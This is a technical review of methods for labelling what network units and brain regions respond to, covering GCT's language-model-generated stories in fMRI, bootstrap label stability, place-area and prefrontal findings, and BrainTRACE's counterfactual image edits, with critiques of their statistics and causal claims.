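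| Network | Network Dissection: top concept | Concepts for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: top concept | Concepts for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Network Dissection gave the most stable labels in the table on one network and the least stable on another, so a method that is stable on one network may not be stable on the next. Even where labels are fairly stable, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect can disagree about the same unit, and resampling can't show which label is right. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection tended to choose concrete concepts, while CLIP-Dissect chose some abstract ones, such as "fostering".

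Yan and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee that the short list contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin. It also treats the 100 runs as independent trials on fresh data, but they all reuse the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, all 100 runs can have the same error.

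The formula also appears to contain an error. When all 100 runs choose the same concept, the sum that gives the guaranteed probability has no terms, so the formula guarantees only a probability of at least zero. The argument seems to require a sum with many more terms, which would fix this case but not the lack of independence. The bootstrap is still a useful check, but its results shouldn't count as proof that a label is right.

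Yan and colleagues give the example of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of its units might appear to respond to cloudy lungs but actually respond to markings used by one hospital. If all the dataset's images of cloudy lungs come from that hospital, every resample will support the wrong label.

GCT could adopt the bootstrap with little extra computation. Yan and colleagues found that 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect on one network, because they computed the activations once and reused them. For a voxel, a researcher could likewise run every n-gram through the encoding model once, then resample the corpus and repeat the labelling. Resampling whole stories would be better than resampling single n-grams, since phrases from the same story are not independent. The researcher would also have to group labels with the same meaning, because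 the helper model can produce "cooking" in one run and "food preparation" in the next. SASC picks its 30 phrases at random, so repeating the procedure without resampling would show how much of the variation comes from SASC itself.

A network unit has no stability score like GCT's, because there is no fitted model to replace with another. Its label can still change with the probing dataset. A voxel's label can change with either the fitted model or the probing dataset, so it should be checked against changes in both.

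### Voxels with two explanations

The bootstrap guarantee assumes that there is one right concept, but a polysemantic voxel or unit has more than one. If the labels for a voxel split evenly between "food preparation" and "clock times", we can't tell from the counts whether the evidence is too weak to choose between them or both are right.

Antonello and colleagues tried to drive polysemantic voxels using two explanations for each, and usually only one of the two worked. Most of these voxels may have a single real preference, with the other explanation coming from a flaw in the encoding model. But both explanations could also be right, with one failing because of noise. If each has an independent 50% chance of passing its test, both will pass a quarter of the time and exactly one will pass half of the time. One success is more common than two whenever the chance of passing is below two-thirds.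 Each score is based on a small number of paragraphs, so a correct explanation could easily have a chance that low.

Chance could also make the result look better than it is. If a label passes whenever its driving score is above zero, a label with no effect will pass half of the time. With two such labels, exactly one will pass for half of the voxels. To tell real effects from chance, a researcher would need more paragraphs for each explanation, and some written for explanations that nobody expects to work.

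The encoding models built from questions also suggested that a single phrase is often not enough to explain a response. Antonello and colleagues accept that a label can be a partial description. When a label passes its experimental test, they take this as evidence that the named feature affects the response, without ruling out other features. They also warn that different encoding models could yield different but equally valid explanations.

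That warning makes a low stability score harder to interpret. Suppose a voxel responds to both food and clock times, and the LLaMA model captures mainly the food while the OPT model captures mainly the times. Their predictions will correlate poorly, and GCT will drop the voxel from the experiment, even though each model's label would have been correct.

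## Comparing brain regions and searching for new ones

Most theories in neuroscience concern regions, such as an area that responds to places or bodies, rather than single voxels. Averaging over a region also cancels some of the noise that made most single-voxel labels uncertain. Antonello and colleagues therefore applied GCT to regions as well. They began with well-known areas, then looked for differences between similar areas and for areas nobody had described.

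### From a voxel to a region

Only the module changes. For a region R, its output for a text x is

f_R(x) = average over the voxels v in R of ½ [LLaMA prediction for v + OPT prediction for v]

The driving score likewise uses the region's average response.

Averaging over a region can hide differences inside it. If half the voxels respond to food and half to clock times, phrases of both kinds will rank high, and the label may fit neither half well. This may be a real problem, because in maps of S02's responses, some parts of a region responded more strongly than others to the region's own paragraph.

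The researchers chose eight regions and located them in each person with separate localizer scans. For example, a localizer scan finds a face area by comparing responses to pictures of faces with responses to pictures of other things.

| Region | Usual description | GCT label |
|---|---|---|
| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | bodies | body parts |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | scenes | scenes and settings |
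| Occipital place area (OPA) | scenes | direction and location descriptions |
| Retrosplenial cortex (RSC) | scenes and navigation | travel and location names |
| Intraparietal sulcus (IPS) | attention and space | descriptive elements of scenes or objects |
| Posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS) | social perception | verbal interactions |
| Occipital face area (OFA) | faces | personal growth and reflection |
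| Superior ventral premotor area (sPMv) | speech | time and numbers |

In S02, all eight regions responded significantly more to their own paragraphs than to the others (p < 0.05 after correction). This result was much clearer than the one for single voxels.

Antonello and colleagues say that the labels match the regions' known selectivity, and give EBA and PPA as examples. Those are two of the best matches. "Personal growth and reflection" is a strange label for a face area, and "time and numbers" is not much better for a speech area. (Another list in the preprint has "conversational transitions" and "dialogue and responses" for these two regions, so the labels may depend on the person or the version of the analysis.)

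The mismatches may not be errors. Researchers know most of these areas from responses to pictures, while GCT tests responses to text, and a face area might respond to something else when a person reads. But the odd labels passed the scanner test just as the sensible ones did, so a pass is poor evidence that GCT has found what a region is mainly for.

The prompts also make it hard to compare scores between regions. Because so many of the labels involved places, the researchers told GPT-4 to leave specific place names out of the paragraphs for PPA and OPA, and to leave out all locations for most of the other regions. Only the RSC paragraphs could freely name places. RSC had one of the stronger effects, but the text it was compared with contained fewer place names than an ordinary story would.

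### Telling three place areas apart

RSC, PPA and OPA all respond to places. In S02, the paragraphs written for each area also raised the responses of the other two. The original labels were therefore accurate enough to pass the test but too broad to distinguish the areas.

To find out what distinguishes them, the researchers looked for differential explanations, which describe text that should raise one region while keeping the others low. A natural module for this is the difference between one region's predicted response and the average of the others. For PPA,

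g_PPA(x) = f_PPA(x) − ½ [f_RSC(x) + f_OPA(x)]

The new stories also had to separate topics that usually occur together, such as location names and directions. The prompts for the RSC-only stories specified location names and excluded directions.

In participant S02, "location names" raised activity in RSC more than in the other two areas, and "unappetizing foods" did the same for PPA (p < 0.001 for each). "Spatial positioning and directions", the label for OPA, raised activity in all three areas, so it did not single out OPA. In participant S03, the researchers separated all three areas, which made five successes in six attempts.

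GCT distinguished OPA, PPA and RSC in S03 but not in S02, although Microsoft Research reports that it "teased the three apart". Its announcement is also wrong to describe the areas as "long thought interchangeable". *Scene-Selectivity and Retinotopy in Medial Parietal Cortex* (2016) had already described a proposed division of labour, with OPA and PPA more involved in the visual side of scenes and landmarks, and RSC in spatial memory and navigation.

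*Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* (2025) suggests more specifically that PPA may help people recognise what kind of place they are in, OPA may help them find a path through what they can see, and RSC may help them head for somewhere out of sight. The first two abilities also seem to develop at different ages. According to *Sensitivity to length and angle information develops early in PPA, but late in OPA* (2026), children can recognise kinds of places about as well as adults at about age 5, but can't find a path through a scene as well as adults until about age 8.

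*Two Distinct Scene-Processing Networks Connecting Vision and Memory* (2016) called the functional distinction between OPA and the back part of PPA unclear. GCT had mixed results on a similar comparison because it could not find text that raised the response of S02's OPA alone.

The RSC result fits the proposed division of labour fairly well, because someone who reads "Tokyo" has no scene to look at and has to rely on memories of the city. The result also adds a detail that the earlier accounts didn't explicitly predict, which is the kind of contribution one hopes GCT will make.

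### What "unappetizing foods" says about a place area

The label for PPA looks absurd until one remembers that it describes a difference. Take two phrases with invented predictions:

| Phrase | PPA | RSC | OPA | g_PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a long corridor | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| cold, greasy stew | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

In this example, PPA responds four times as strongly to the corridor as to the stew, but so do its neighbours, so the stew ranks higher on the difference. SASC would then give the difference a food label, even though PPA is mainly a place area. The scanner test also tested the difference, so its low p-value doesn't show that PPA responds strongly to bad food.

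PPA's location may explain why food came up. PPA is on the underside of the brain, while OPA is on the side and RSC is on the inner surface. Researchers have reported food-selective responses on the underside, and GCT's "food preparation" paragraphs also raised activity there, near another face area. If the PPA region of interest included a little food-responsive tissue, food would distinguish it from the other two place areas, but this difference would not be evidence about how PPA handles places.

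Researchers also disagree about what the food responses mean. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* notes that earlier studies agreed only poorly to moderately on where food pictures activate the brain. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (2024) argues that the responses occur because food is a kind of object that people pick up and use. If so, a story about tools might separate PPA from its neighbours as well as a story about food does.

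None of this explains the word "unappetizing", which could reflect a response to disgust or to descriptions of texture, or could be an accident of which food phrases appeared in the podcasts. Testing the areas with stories about delicious food and stories about disgusting things that nobody eats would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does that, the result is good evidence that PPA and the other two areas respond differently to text, but weak evidence about why.

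### Searching prefrontal cortex

Prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, is a good place to look for new areas. Earlier work suggested that it contains many small specialised areas. Studies that average over many people tend to miss these areas because their exact positions differ from person to person. GCT avoids this problem because it analyses one person at a time.

Antonello and colleagues covered the prefrontal cortex of S02 and S03 with small circular patches and ran SASC on each. They kept the patches with a stability score (agreement between the LLaMA and OPT models) of at least 0.6. They used a keyword search to sort the labels into four common categories, and GPT-4 wrote stories to test these categories in a new scanning experiment.

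| | S02 | S03 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate patches | 582 | 535 |
| Stability score of 0.6 or more | 73 (13%) | 128 (24%) |
| Significantly driven | 47 | 21 |
| Share of stable patches driven | 64% | 16% |

Overall, about a third of the stable patches passed. If the keyword search left some stable patches out of the experiment, the rates among those tested would be higher.

The gap between 64% and 16% is surprising, because S03's encoding models were slightly more accurate than S02's and both people moved their heads by similarly small amounts. One possible reason is the amount of data. Because a significance test has a sharp cutoff, a moderate difference in noise can produce a large difference in how many patches pass. The correction for multiple tests widens the gap, because its cutoff gets stricter when fewer patches have low p-values. The cutoff is p = 0.032 with 47 passes out of 73, and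 p = 0.008 with 21 out of 128.

Suppose every stable patch in a person had the same true effect and the errors followed a bell curve. A pass rate of 64% would then mean that the effect was about 2.2 times its standard error in S02, and 16% would mean about 1.4 times in S03. If the true effects were equally large in both people, the whole gap could arise from S02 having about 2.4 times as much data as S03. S02 read three times as many stories as S03 in the single-voxel experiment, so a similar imbalance here would be enough to explain the gap.

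Another possible reason is that the patches overlap. The preprint gives their mean size as 1,019 voxels. With voxels 2.6 millimetres on a side, that is about 18 cubic centimetres per patch, so 582 separate patches would fill about ten litres, several times the volume of a human brain. Either the patches overlap heavily, or the figure counts something smaller than scanner voxels, such as points on a map of the cortical surface.

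If the patches overlap heavily, one responsive area could make dozens of them pass. S02's 47 passes might then come from a few areas, and the difference between 47 and 21 would be weak evidence about how many specialised areas each person has. Counting separate clusters and reporting their sizes would be more informative than counting patches.

### The four kinds of area

Antonello and colleagues describe candidate areas for four topics, many of them in similar places in both people:

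- **Recognition.** A small area near the top of the inner surface of the frontal lobe (Brodmann area 9) responds when one person notices another, as in "the guard spotted us". Earlier studies linked this part of the brain to reasoning about other people's minds.
- **Dialogue.** An area near the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area, a region involved in producing speech, responds to words such as "said" and "told".
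- **Clock times.** An area further forward on the side of the frontal lobe (near Brodmann area 46) responds to phrases such as "one o'clock".
- **Measurements.** Areas that respond to phrases such as "fifty feet" partly coincide with those for clock times.

The best evidence that these areas are real is that the area for each topic is in a similar place in two people, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had used S02's map to predict one location for each topic and then tested only those locations in S03.

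The labels are less certain. Clock times and measurements both contain numbers, and the researchers suggest that a network in the right prefrontal cortex specialises in processing numbers. If so, "three friends" should activate the clock-time area about as strongly as "one o'clock", and the area is not specific to clock times. The preprint links both categories to earlier findings about calculation, but Microsoft Research lists them as separate discoveries and calls them "distinctions no one had gone looking for".

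The candidate dialogue area has a similar problem, because a paragraph full of "said" and "told" also has several characters, quotations and changes of speaker. Antonello and colleagues think the area's position near Broca's area supports theories that the brain understands language about an action partly by using the areas that perform the action. This inference seems weak, because the candidate is near the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area, while speech production in most people depends mainly on the left hemisphere.

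A significant driving score also doesn't show that a patch is a distinct area. If a much larger part of prefrontal cortex responded to dialogue, every patch inside it would have a significant score. To establish a new region, a researcher would need to show that the response falls off at its edges and that neighbouring tissue responds to something else.

### From a failed search to sameness

One difference is enough to show that two regions aren't alike, but it is much harder to show that they are alike, because they might still respond differently to some untested kind of text. Antonello and colleagues suggest that GCT can help here too. If a thorough search finds no text that separates the two regions, that is some evidence that none exists.

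They tried this on the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) describe these areas as strongly interconnected, selective for language, and active whether people hear language or see it. Many researchers have proposed that the areas do different jobs, such as handling word meanings or grammar, but they have often been hard to tell apart in fMRI studies.

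The researchers took five regions of the network in S02 and S03. For each region, they looked for an explanation of how it differed from the average of the other four, then tested stories written to fit that explanation. The scores were generally close to zero or slightly positive. None of the five stood out as RSC did among the place areas.

The argument from this result to sameness is:

1. If two regions responded to different things, GCT would probably find a story that separates them.
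2. GCT found no such story.
3. So the regions probably respond to the same things.

Antonello and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on the first step. How much it depends on it is easy to work out. Let s be the chance that GCT finds a separating story when the regions really do differ. If the regions are alike, the search will nearly always fail, and if they differ, it will fail with probability 1 − s. A failure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of sameness by about

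1 / (1 − s)

If s is 0.9, the odds rise tenfold. If s is 0.5 they only double, and if s is 0.1 they hardly change.

GCT separated the place areas in five of six attempts, which gives a rough estimate for s of about 0.83 and would multiply the odds by six. But short phrases can express how the place areas differ in what they respond to. If parts of the language network differ in a way that short phrases can't express, s could be close to zero. Repeating the search in more regions and more people wouldn't help then, because every attempt would fail for the same reason.

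### Differences that GCT would miss

There is good evidence for such a difference. In *Neural populations in the language network differ in the size of their temporal receptive windows*, Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024) studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients read sequences of eight words, one word at a time. The sequences were sentences, lists of unconnected words, made-up words in a grammatical frame ("the gar was swarbing the mume"), or lists of made-up words.

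In the first six patients, 177 electrodes responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Regev and colleagues sorted these electrodes into three groups by how their activity changed over the eight words. At 52% of the electrodes, activity built up slowly over the whole sentence. At 38%, it rose faster and levelled off after about three words, and at the remaining 10% it went up and down with each word. A simple model reproduced these patterns with one adjustable timescale, the window of preceding text that affects the response to the current word. The windows for the three groups were about six, four and one words.

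GCT will almost certainly miss this, because three-word phrases are too short to distinguish a four-word window from a six-word one. The driving paragraphs don't help either, because they differ in topic but all consist of normal sentences. A population with a short window and one with a long window could therefore respond equally to every paragraph in the story.

fMRI would also blur the difference. A word appeared every 0.45 or 0.7 seconds, so three or four words could go by between one scanner reading and the next, and the blood response smears them further. When Regev and colleagues averaged the electrode responses over time, the patterns became much harder to distinguish. In MIT News' *Scientists find neurons that process language on different timescales*, Evelina Fedorenko, the study's senior author, adds that the three kinds of population are mixed together in space, "so we can't see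 these distinctions with fMRI".

This mixing means that the electrode results don't flatly contradict the GCT result. If every region contains all three kinds of population in similar proportions, the regions can be alike on average even though the populations within each region differ. Blank and Fedorenko (2020), in *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, support the idea that the regions are alike on average. They located the language regions separately in each person, played them stories in the scanner, and found that temporal and frontal regions were each sensitive to both words and sentences.

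But the proportions may not be quite equal. MIT News reports that populations with the shortest window were mostly in the back part of the temporal lobe, while the other two kinds were spread more evenly. Only 18 of the original 177 electrodes had the shortest window, so their exact distribution is uncertain, but the pattern could be a real difference between regions that a search based on topics can't detect.

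Schroën, Gunter and colleagues (2023), in *Causal evidence for a coordinated temporal interplay within the language network*, disrupted brain activity with magnetic pulses while recording the brain's electrical signals. They found that temporal and frontal language areas matter at different moments, fractions of a second apart, which is probably too close together for fMRI to show.

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain corresponds to layered hierarchy of large language models* (2025) gives more mixed evidence. Using electrodes, the researchers found that deeper layers of a language model best matched brain activity at later moments in a frontal language area and two areas towards the front of the temporal lobe. Correlations between layer and timing were above 0.9 in those two temporal areas. The pattern didn't hold in an area near the auditory cortex. These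 results separate early from late stages of language processing, but the three later areas look rather similar, which is closer to what GCT found.

In the GCT result, the five regions responded similarly within each person, but the pattern differed greatly between S02 and S03. If the network had firm preferences for certain topics, the two people would probably share more of them. Perhaps the preferences are weak, and much of the similarity within a person comes from influences that affect all five regions at once, such as how closely the person attended to each paragraph. Such influences would make the regions look more alike than they are.

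The search therefore supports only a claim about topics. In two people, GCT found no topic that clearly raised activity in one part of the language network above the rest. For stronger evidence that the parts are the same, researchers would have to report how large a difference their data could have missed, and show that the same search can distinguish regions that differ in timescale or grammar. Distinguishing such regions would require longer phrases, and stories that vary in sentence structure as well as topic.

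## Separating the named concept from what occurs with it

GCT tested the label "birthdays" in S02. A paragraph about a birthday usually also mentions guests, a party, presents and cake, so a raised response to it is as much evidence for "parties" and "cake" as for "birthdays". Antonello and colleagues suspect that the voxel responds to social gatherings in general.

The evidence for this voxel is weak. Its driving score of 0.26 equals S02's average, but the likely error in a single score could be nearly as large as the score itself. Responses during the paragraphs also matched the map for the word "birthday" from an older, readable encoding model, with a correlation of 0.32. That model describes each word by how often it occurs near 985 other words. "Birthday", "party" and "cake" occur near many of the same words, so their maps are probably similar, and this match can't distinguish between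 them either.

### Four labels that pass the same test

Suppose one voxel responds to birthdays, another to children's birthdays, a third to social gatherings and a fourth to cake. The table gives their invented responses, in standard deviations, to six paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Birthdays | Children's birthdays | Social gatherings | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's birthday party, with guests and cake | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
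| A man repairs a bicycle alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A nurse turns forty, alone on a night shift | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A boy turns seven while ill in bed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Old classmates meet at a reunion | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A woman eats cake alone after work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

A test that compares the party with the bicycle repair gives all four voxels a score of 0.6, so all four would pass as "birthdays" voxels. The label is too broad for the second voxel and too narrow for the third. The fourth voxel responds to cake, and the label names something that tends to occur with it. Responses to the last four paragraphs distinguish the voxels. A real voxel may respond to several of these things, and its responses to the same paragraphs would then show roughly how much each one contributes.

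GCT compares the paragraph on a voxel's own topic with paragraphs on the other 16 topics. For S02, the "food preparation" paragraphs could help test the rival label "cake", but none of the other topics was a social gathering, so the stories can't distinguish a response to birthdays from a response to parties.

Close comparisons, such as birthdays against reunions, also need more data because they have few paragraphs on both sides. If paragraph means vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, the rough upper limit from S02's scores, and there are k paragraphs of each kind, the difference has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/k). Even if removing the birthday removed the whole 0.26, it would take about 43 paragraphs of each kind to make the difference twice its standard error, and S02 read only six about birthdays.

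### How BrainTRACE builds the rival inputs

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Causality*, describe a method that automatically produces such comparisons for pictures, which they call both BrainCause and BrainTRACE. It works in the opposite direction to GCT, starting from a concept and searching for voxels that respond to it.

The brain data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at about 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner. Golbari and colleagues used data from the four people who completed every session. They predicted each voxel's response to any picture with an encoding model, and dropped voxels whose predictions correlated below 0.2 with held-out recordings. They also drew up a list of 260 concepts, using ChatGPT to help.

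For each concept, BrainTRACE assembles three kinds of picture:

- **Pictures of the concept.** A language model writes 300 varied descriptions, and an image generator draws one picture from each. The search uses 200 of them, and the evaluation uses the other 100.
- **Pictures of related concepts without it.** The language model proposes ten concepts that resemble the target or tend to appear with it, and writes ten descriptions of each. For a person surfing, the list might include a beach, a wave and a man fishing.
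- **Edits that remove the concept.** The language model writes ten instructions for changing a picture so that it no longer shows the concept, and an image editor carries them out. A human face might disappear or become an animal's face. The search uses edits of 50 pictures, and the evaluation uses edits of another 20.

An edited picture of the third kind is a counterfactual stimulus, an input that lacks the named concept but is otherwise as close as possible to the original. Another model, which takes both pictures and text, then classifies the concept as present or absent. BrainTRACE discards any related or edited picture in which the model still detects the concept. Out of 100 related pictures, about 80 to 100 remain.

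The encoding model predicts a voxel's response to every remaining picture, and BrainTRACE computes three scores:

activation score = mean response to pictures of the concept

related-concept score = activation score − mean response to the 10 related pictures that excite the voxel most

edit score = mean, over the originals, of (response to the original − highest response to any of its edits)

The specificity score is the average of the related-concept score and the edit score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voxel's mean response is 1.5 to pictures of faces, 1.1 to the ten related pictures that excite it most, and 0.9 to the most exciting edit of each original. If the originals also average 1.5, the related-concept score is 0.4, the edit score is 0.6 and the specificity score is 0.5. BrainTRACE can take as its candidate region either every voxel with a score above zero or a fixed number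 of the highest-ranked voxels.

Using the hardest pictures makes this a strict test. If responses to 90 related pictures follow a bell curve, the top ten average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. To score above zero, a region's response to the concept must therefore exceed its mean response to the related pictures by more than that amount. A region that prefers faces by a smaller margin gets a negative score, even though its preference may be real.

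The final verdict combines specificity with coverage, which is how many of the photographs that people actually saw show the concept and its rivals.

| | Good coverage | Poor coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High specificity | Confident discovery | Promising, so propose new scans |
| Low specificity | Rejection | Inconclusive |

This is a sensible way to treat missing data, because a poor score on measured responses is little evidence against a region responding to dogs if hardly any of the photographs show one. BrainTRACE then lists pictures for a follow-up scan, including edited ones. Golbari and colleagues report no scans with these pictures, so the follow-up remains a proposal.

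### Results on predicted responses

To see how often a strong response is misleading, Golbari and colleagues used the approach of an earlier method, MindSimulator, to locate a region for each of the 260 concepts in one person's brain. This approach retrieves photographs that match a concept and picks the voxels with the highest predicted responses to them. On the evaluation pictures, 73.4% of these regions had a negative specificity score. The region for surfing, for example, kept responding to related pictures without surfing, so it probably responds to water, people or posture.

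When the researchers chose voxels by specificity and withheld concepts that scored badly during the search, 38.7% of concepts passed on the evaluation pictures and 23% failed. They presumably withheld the other 38.3%. If so, the failure rate among the concepts they did report was roughly half that of the activation method, but still about 37% by BrainTRACE's own standard.

The comparison below uses each method's best 50 concepts, with a region of 100 voxels for each concept, and averages the results over the four people. Max Activation picks the voxels with the highest predicted responses to the generated pictures. "Checked" means that a model first removed photographs that didn't clearly show the concept.

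| Method | Predicted: activation | Predicted: related concepts | Predicted: edits | Measured: activation | Measured: related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Activation | 2.76 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| MindSimulator | 1.89 | −0.44 | 0.23 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| MindSimulator, checked | 2.13 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| BrainTRACE | 2.05 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.71 |

On the predicted responses, BrainTRACE has by far the best specificity but somewhat lower activation than Max Activation. The MindSimulator regions fail on related concepts but pass the edit test on average, so removing the concept lowered their predicted responses. Max Activation has small positive averages on both tests. These are averages over favourable concepts and can't be converted into failure rates, but they suggest that the failure rate of over 70% is specific to one way of finding regions and one strict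 way of scoring them. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to every study that has located a region by its strongest responses.

### Results on measured responses

The measured columns come from photographs that people saw in the scanner. MindSimulator's related-concept score is −0.44 on predicted responses but 0.27 on measured ones. Its regions did respond more to the concept than to related pictures, at least for its best 50 concepts.

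The difference may arise partly because the measured comparison is easier. BrainTRACE takes the 100 photographs that best match a related concept and favours those least like the target, which tends to leave out the most confusable ones. There may also be only a few suitable photographs, and the ten hardest of 20 are an easier test than the ten hardest of 90. The encoding model could also be wrong, since generated pictures differ from the photographs used to fit it. The two columns don't show how much each of these contributes.

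BrainTRACE still does best on measured responses, at 0.71 against 0.41 for the next method, and it leads in each of the four people. But it ranks voxels partly by a score based on measured responses to photographs of the concept and its rivals, separate from the photographs used in the evaluation. When Golbari and colleagues left this score out, the result fell to 0.45, hardly better than the 0.41 of the checked version of MindSimulator. Ranking voxels by the edit score alone gave 0.21, lower than plain MindSimulator.

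Most of BrainTRACE's advantage on measured responses therefore comes from using measured responses in the search. That is reasonable, but the generated pictures and edits have much less support than the main comparison suggests. Voxels chosen by their predicted responses to edits scored very well on further predicted responses to edits (1.42), but choosing them this way did little to improve the one kind of specificity that could be checked against the recordings. The edits may still identify differences that the photographs don't test, but only a new scan could show whether they do.

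The edits have no column of measured responses because no participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw an edited picture. The edits, which are the part of BrainTRACE that comes closest to isolating a concept, have therefore not been tested in a brain.

Significance tests show a similar gap. For each concept, the researchers compared the region's score with the scores that the same region got for other, clearly different concepts. If 5% or fewer of these were as high, the concept passed. (The exact formula adds one to both counts, so that the p-value can't be zero.)

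| Score | Passed, out of 260 |
|---|---|
| Activation, predicted | 160 |
| Related concepts, predicted | 173 |
| Edits, predicted | 101 |
| Activation, measured | 97 |
| Related concepts, measured | 47 |

About 13 of 260 would pass each test by chance, so even 47 is well above chance. But at most 47 (18%) could have passed all five. Golbari and colleagues point out that many of the others lack enough photographs for a proper test. It is therefore too early either to reject those or to count them as discoveries.

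Better evidence comes from comparing the results with areas already located by other scans, which didn't depend on BrainTRACE or its encoding model. Among the 100 voxels with the highest specificity for words, 99% lay in known word areas. The figure was 99% for bodies, 90% for faces and 74% for places. However, the researchers don't give the same figures for the activation methods, and simpler methods might do about as well on categories as broad as faces and words. The agreement therefore offers less support for narrower findings, such as separate patterns for handwritten text and logos.

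### What an edit can and can't remove

Some concepts, such as "text", are easy to remove from a picture. The image editor can replace the letters on a sign with shapes and leave the sign, the street and the lighting unchanged. If the response falls, the sign alone did not produce it.

A face is harder to isolate because removing it also removes eyes, skin, an expression and perhaps the impression that anyone is there. Replacing it with an animal's face keeps most of these, but this tests whether the face must be human, which is a different question. A researcher who makes several kinds of edit can look at each separately, but the edit score uses only the edit with the highest response, so it doesn't show which change made the difference.

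Other concepts have no parts to remove. A picture of a birthday party may still show a birthday without the candles and banner. When BrainTRACE's own regions failed, the concept was often of this kind, such as "sky", "reflection" or "lighting contrast". Golbari and colleagues found that many of the pictures meant to exclude these concepts still contained them. For example, pictures of other outdoor scenes showed plenty of sky, and the model that was supposed to catch this failed to reject them. The scoring makes such errors worse. If ten of 90 related pictures still contain the concept, those ten are likely to excite the region most and therefore determine the score.

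Edits can also introduce unintended differences. The editor may leave smudged edges or a hand that grips nothing, and it is hard to predict how the encoding model will respond to them. The score is the difference between the predicted responses to the unedited and edited pictures, so it includes any effect of the editing itself. A simple control would be an edit of similar size that leaves the concept in place, such as repainting a wall behind the face. This edit should hardly change the predicted response. Golbari and colleagues don't describe such a control.

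A more basic limit is that BrainTRACE can rule out only the alternatives its language model generates. Golbari and colleagues accept that some regions may be causal "only with respect to the alternatives considered". If the list for surfing contains a beach and a wave but nobody balancing on a skateboard, a region that responds to balancing could be mistaken for one that responds to surfing. In the Harvard Gazette, Wang makes a similar point about researchers, who rely on their own visual intuitions when they choose pictures. A language model can produce a longer list, but it was trained on human writing, so the list probably reflects many of the same intuitions.

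Even a complete list of rivals would miss one of the errors in the birthday table. Pictures of reunions and of cake eaten alone would expose the voxels that respond to gatherings and to cake, but not the voxel that responds only to children's birthdays. Suppose half of the birthday pictures showed children and half showed adults, and this voxel's response was 0.6 to the first half and 0 to the second. Its mean response to birthdays would be 0.3 and its response to every rival would be 0, so the label "birthdays" would get a positive specificity score although it covers twice as much as it should. To catch this, a researcher would have to look at how the responses vary among the birthday pictures and check whether the pictures with weak responses have something in common.

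### What an edit would be for a story

GCT's nearest equivalent is to tell the language model what to leave out. Antonello and colleagues used this to separate topics that tend to occur together. For example, they asked for stories that mention relationships but contain no dialogue or introspection. The resulting maps of brain activity were fairly consistent between people and differed more between topics than the original maps did. This suggests that some of the similarity between the original maps came from shared content.

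But these are new stories, so the characters, setting and style change along with the topic. Editing an existing story would change only a few words. For example, if a paragraph begins "Everyone had come for Maya's birthday" and goes on to describe the guests, the speeches and the cake, replacing "birthday" with "retirement" would keep nearly everything else. A second edit could keep the birthday and remove the guests. Text suits this kind of editing better than pictures do, because a single word can decide what an occasion is.

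A researcher can combine the two edits to write four versions: a birthday with guests, a birthday alone, a retirement with guests and a retirement alone. Every paragraph can then be used in both comparisons, since half mention a birthday and half have guests. At the noise level assumed earlier, about 22 paragraphs of each version would be enough for both comparisons, whereas separate experiments would need nearly twice as many paragraphs in total.

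Stories create a problem that pictures don't, because someone who has just read about Maya's birthday will recognise the retirement version, and that familiarity may change the response. Each GCT label is specific to one person's voxels, so the researcher can't solve this by splitting the two versions between participants. Instead, the researcher can write many stories and give each person one randomly chosen version of each.

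Meaning also carries over from one paragraph to the next. Antonello and colleagues found no sign that a voxel's raised response extended into neighbouring paragraphs, but in their text the topic changed from one paragraph to the next. If Maya's guests are still washing up two paragraphs later, the reader still knows it is her birthday. The edit therefore has to cover the whole episode, and unrelated text has to separate it from the next episode.

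BrainTRACE's rule of using the hardest alternative wouldn't transfer well to scans either. It makes sense for an encoding model, which gives the same prediction every time, but scans are noisy. With ten equally good alternatives and one paragraph for each, at the same noise level, the highest response would exceed the average by about 0.9 standard deviations by chance alone, more than three times the "birthdays" score. Fixing a few alternatives in advance and averaging over several paragraphs for each would be better.

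### What "causal" means here

Antonello and colleagues call an explanation causally related to brain activity if it prescribes a change in the stimulus that produces a specific change in the response. By this definition, "birthdays", "social gatherings" and "cake" could all be causally related to the same voxel, since a paragraph written for any of them might include a party with cake. This fits their claim that an explanation may be partial, but it differs from the everyday sense of finding the cause, which includes ruling out other explanations.

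GCT's developers concede that it may not meet the assumptions of the standard framework, the Neyman–Rubin model. In this model, each unit has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and the effect is the difference between them. Only one of the two can be observed, so researchers compare groups. The usual version assumes that the treatment is the same each time and that treating one unit doesn't affect another.

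Both assumptions are doubtful for GCT. The treatment "a paragraph about birthdays" covers many possible paragraphs, some with cake and some without, and the effect may depend on which one the language model writes. Careful edits help with this problem. Paragraphs in the same story can also affect one another, because a reader interprets each in light of the last, and using separate episodes helps reduce this effect.

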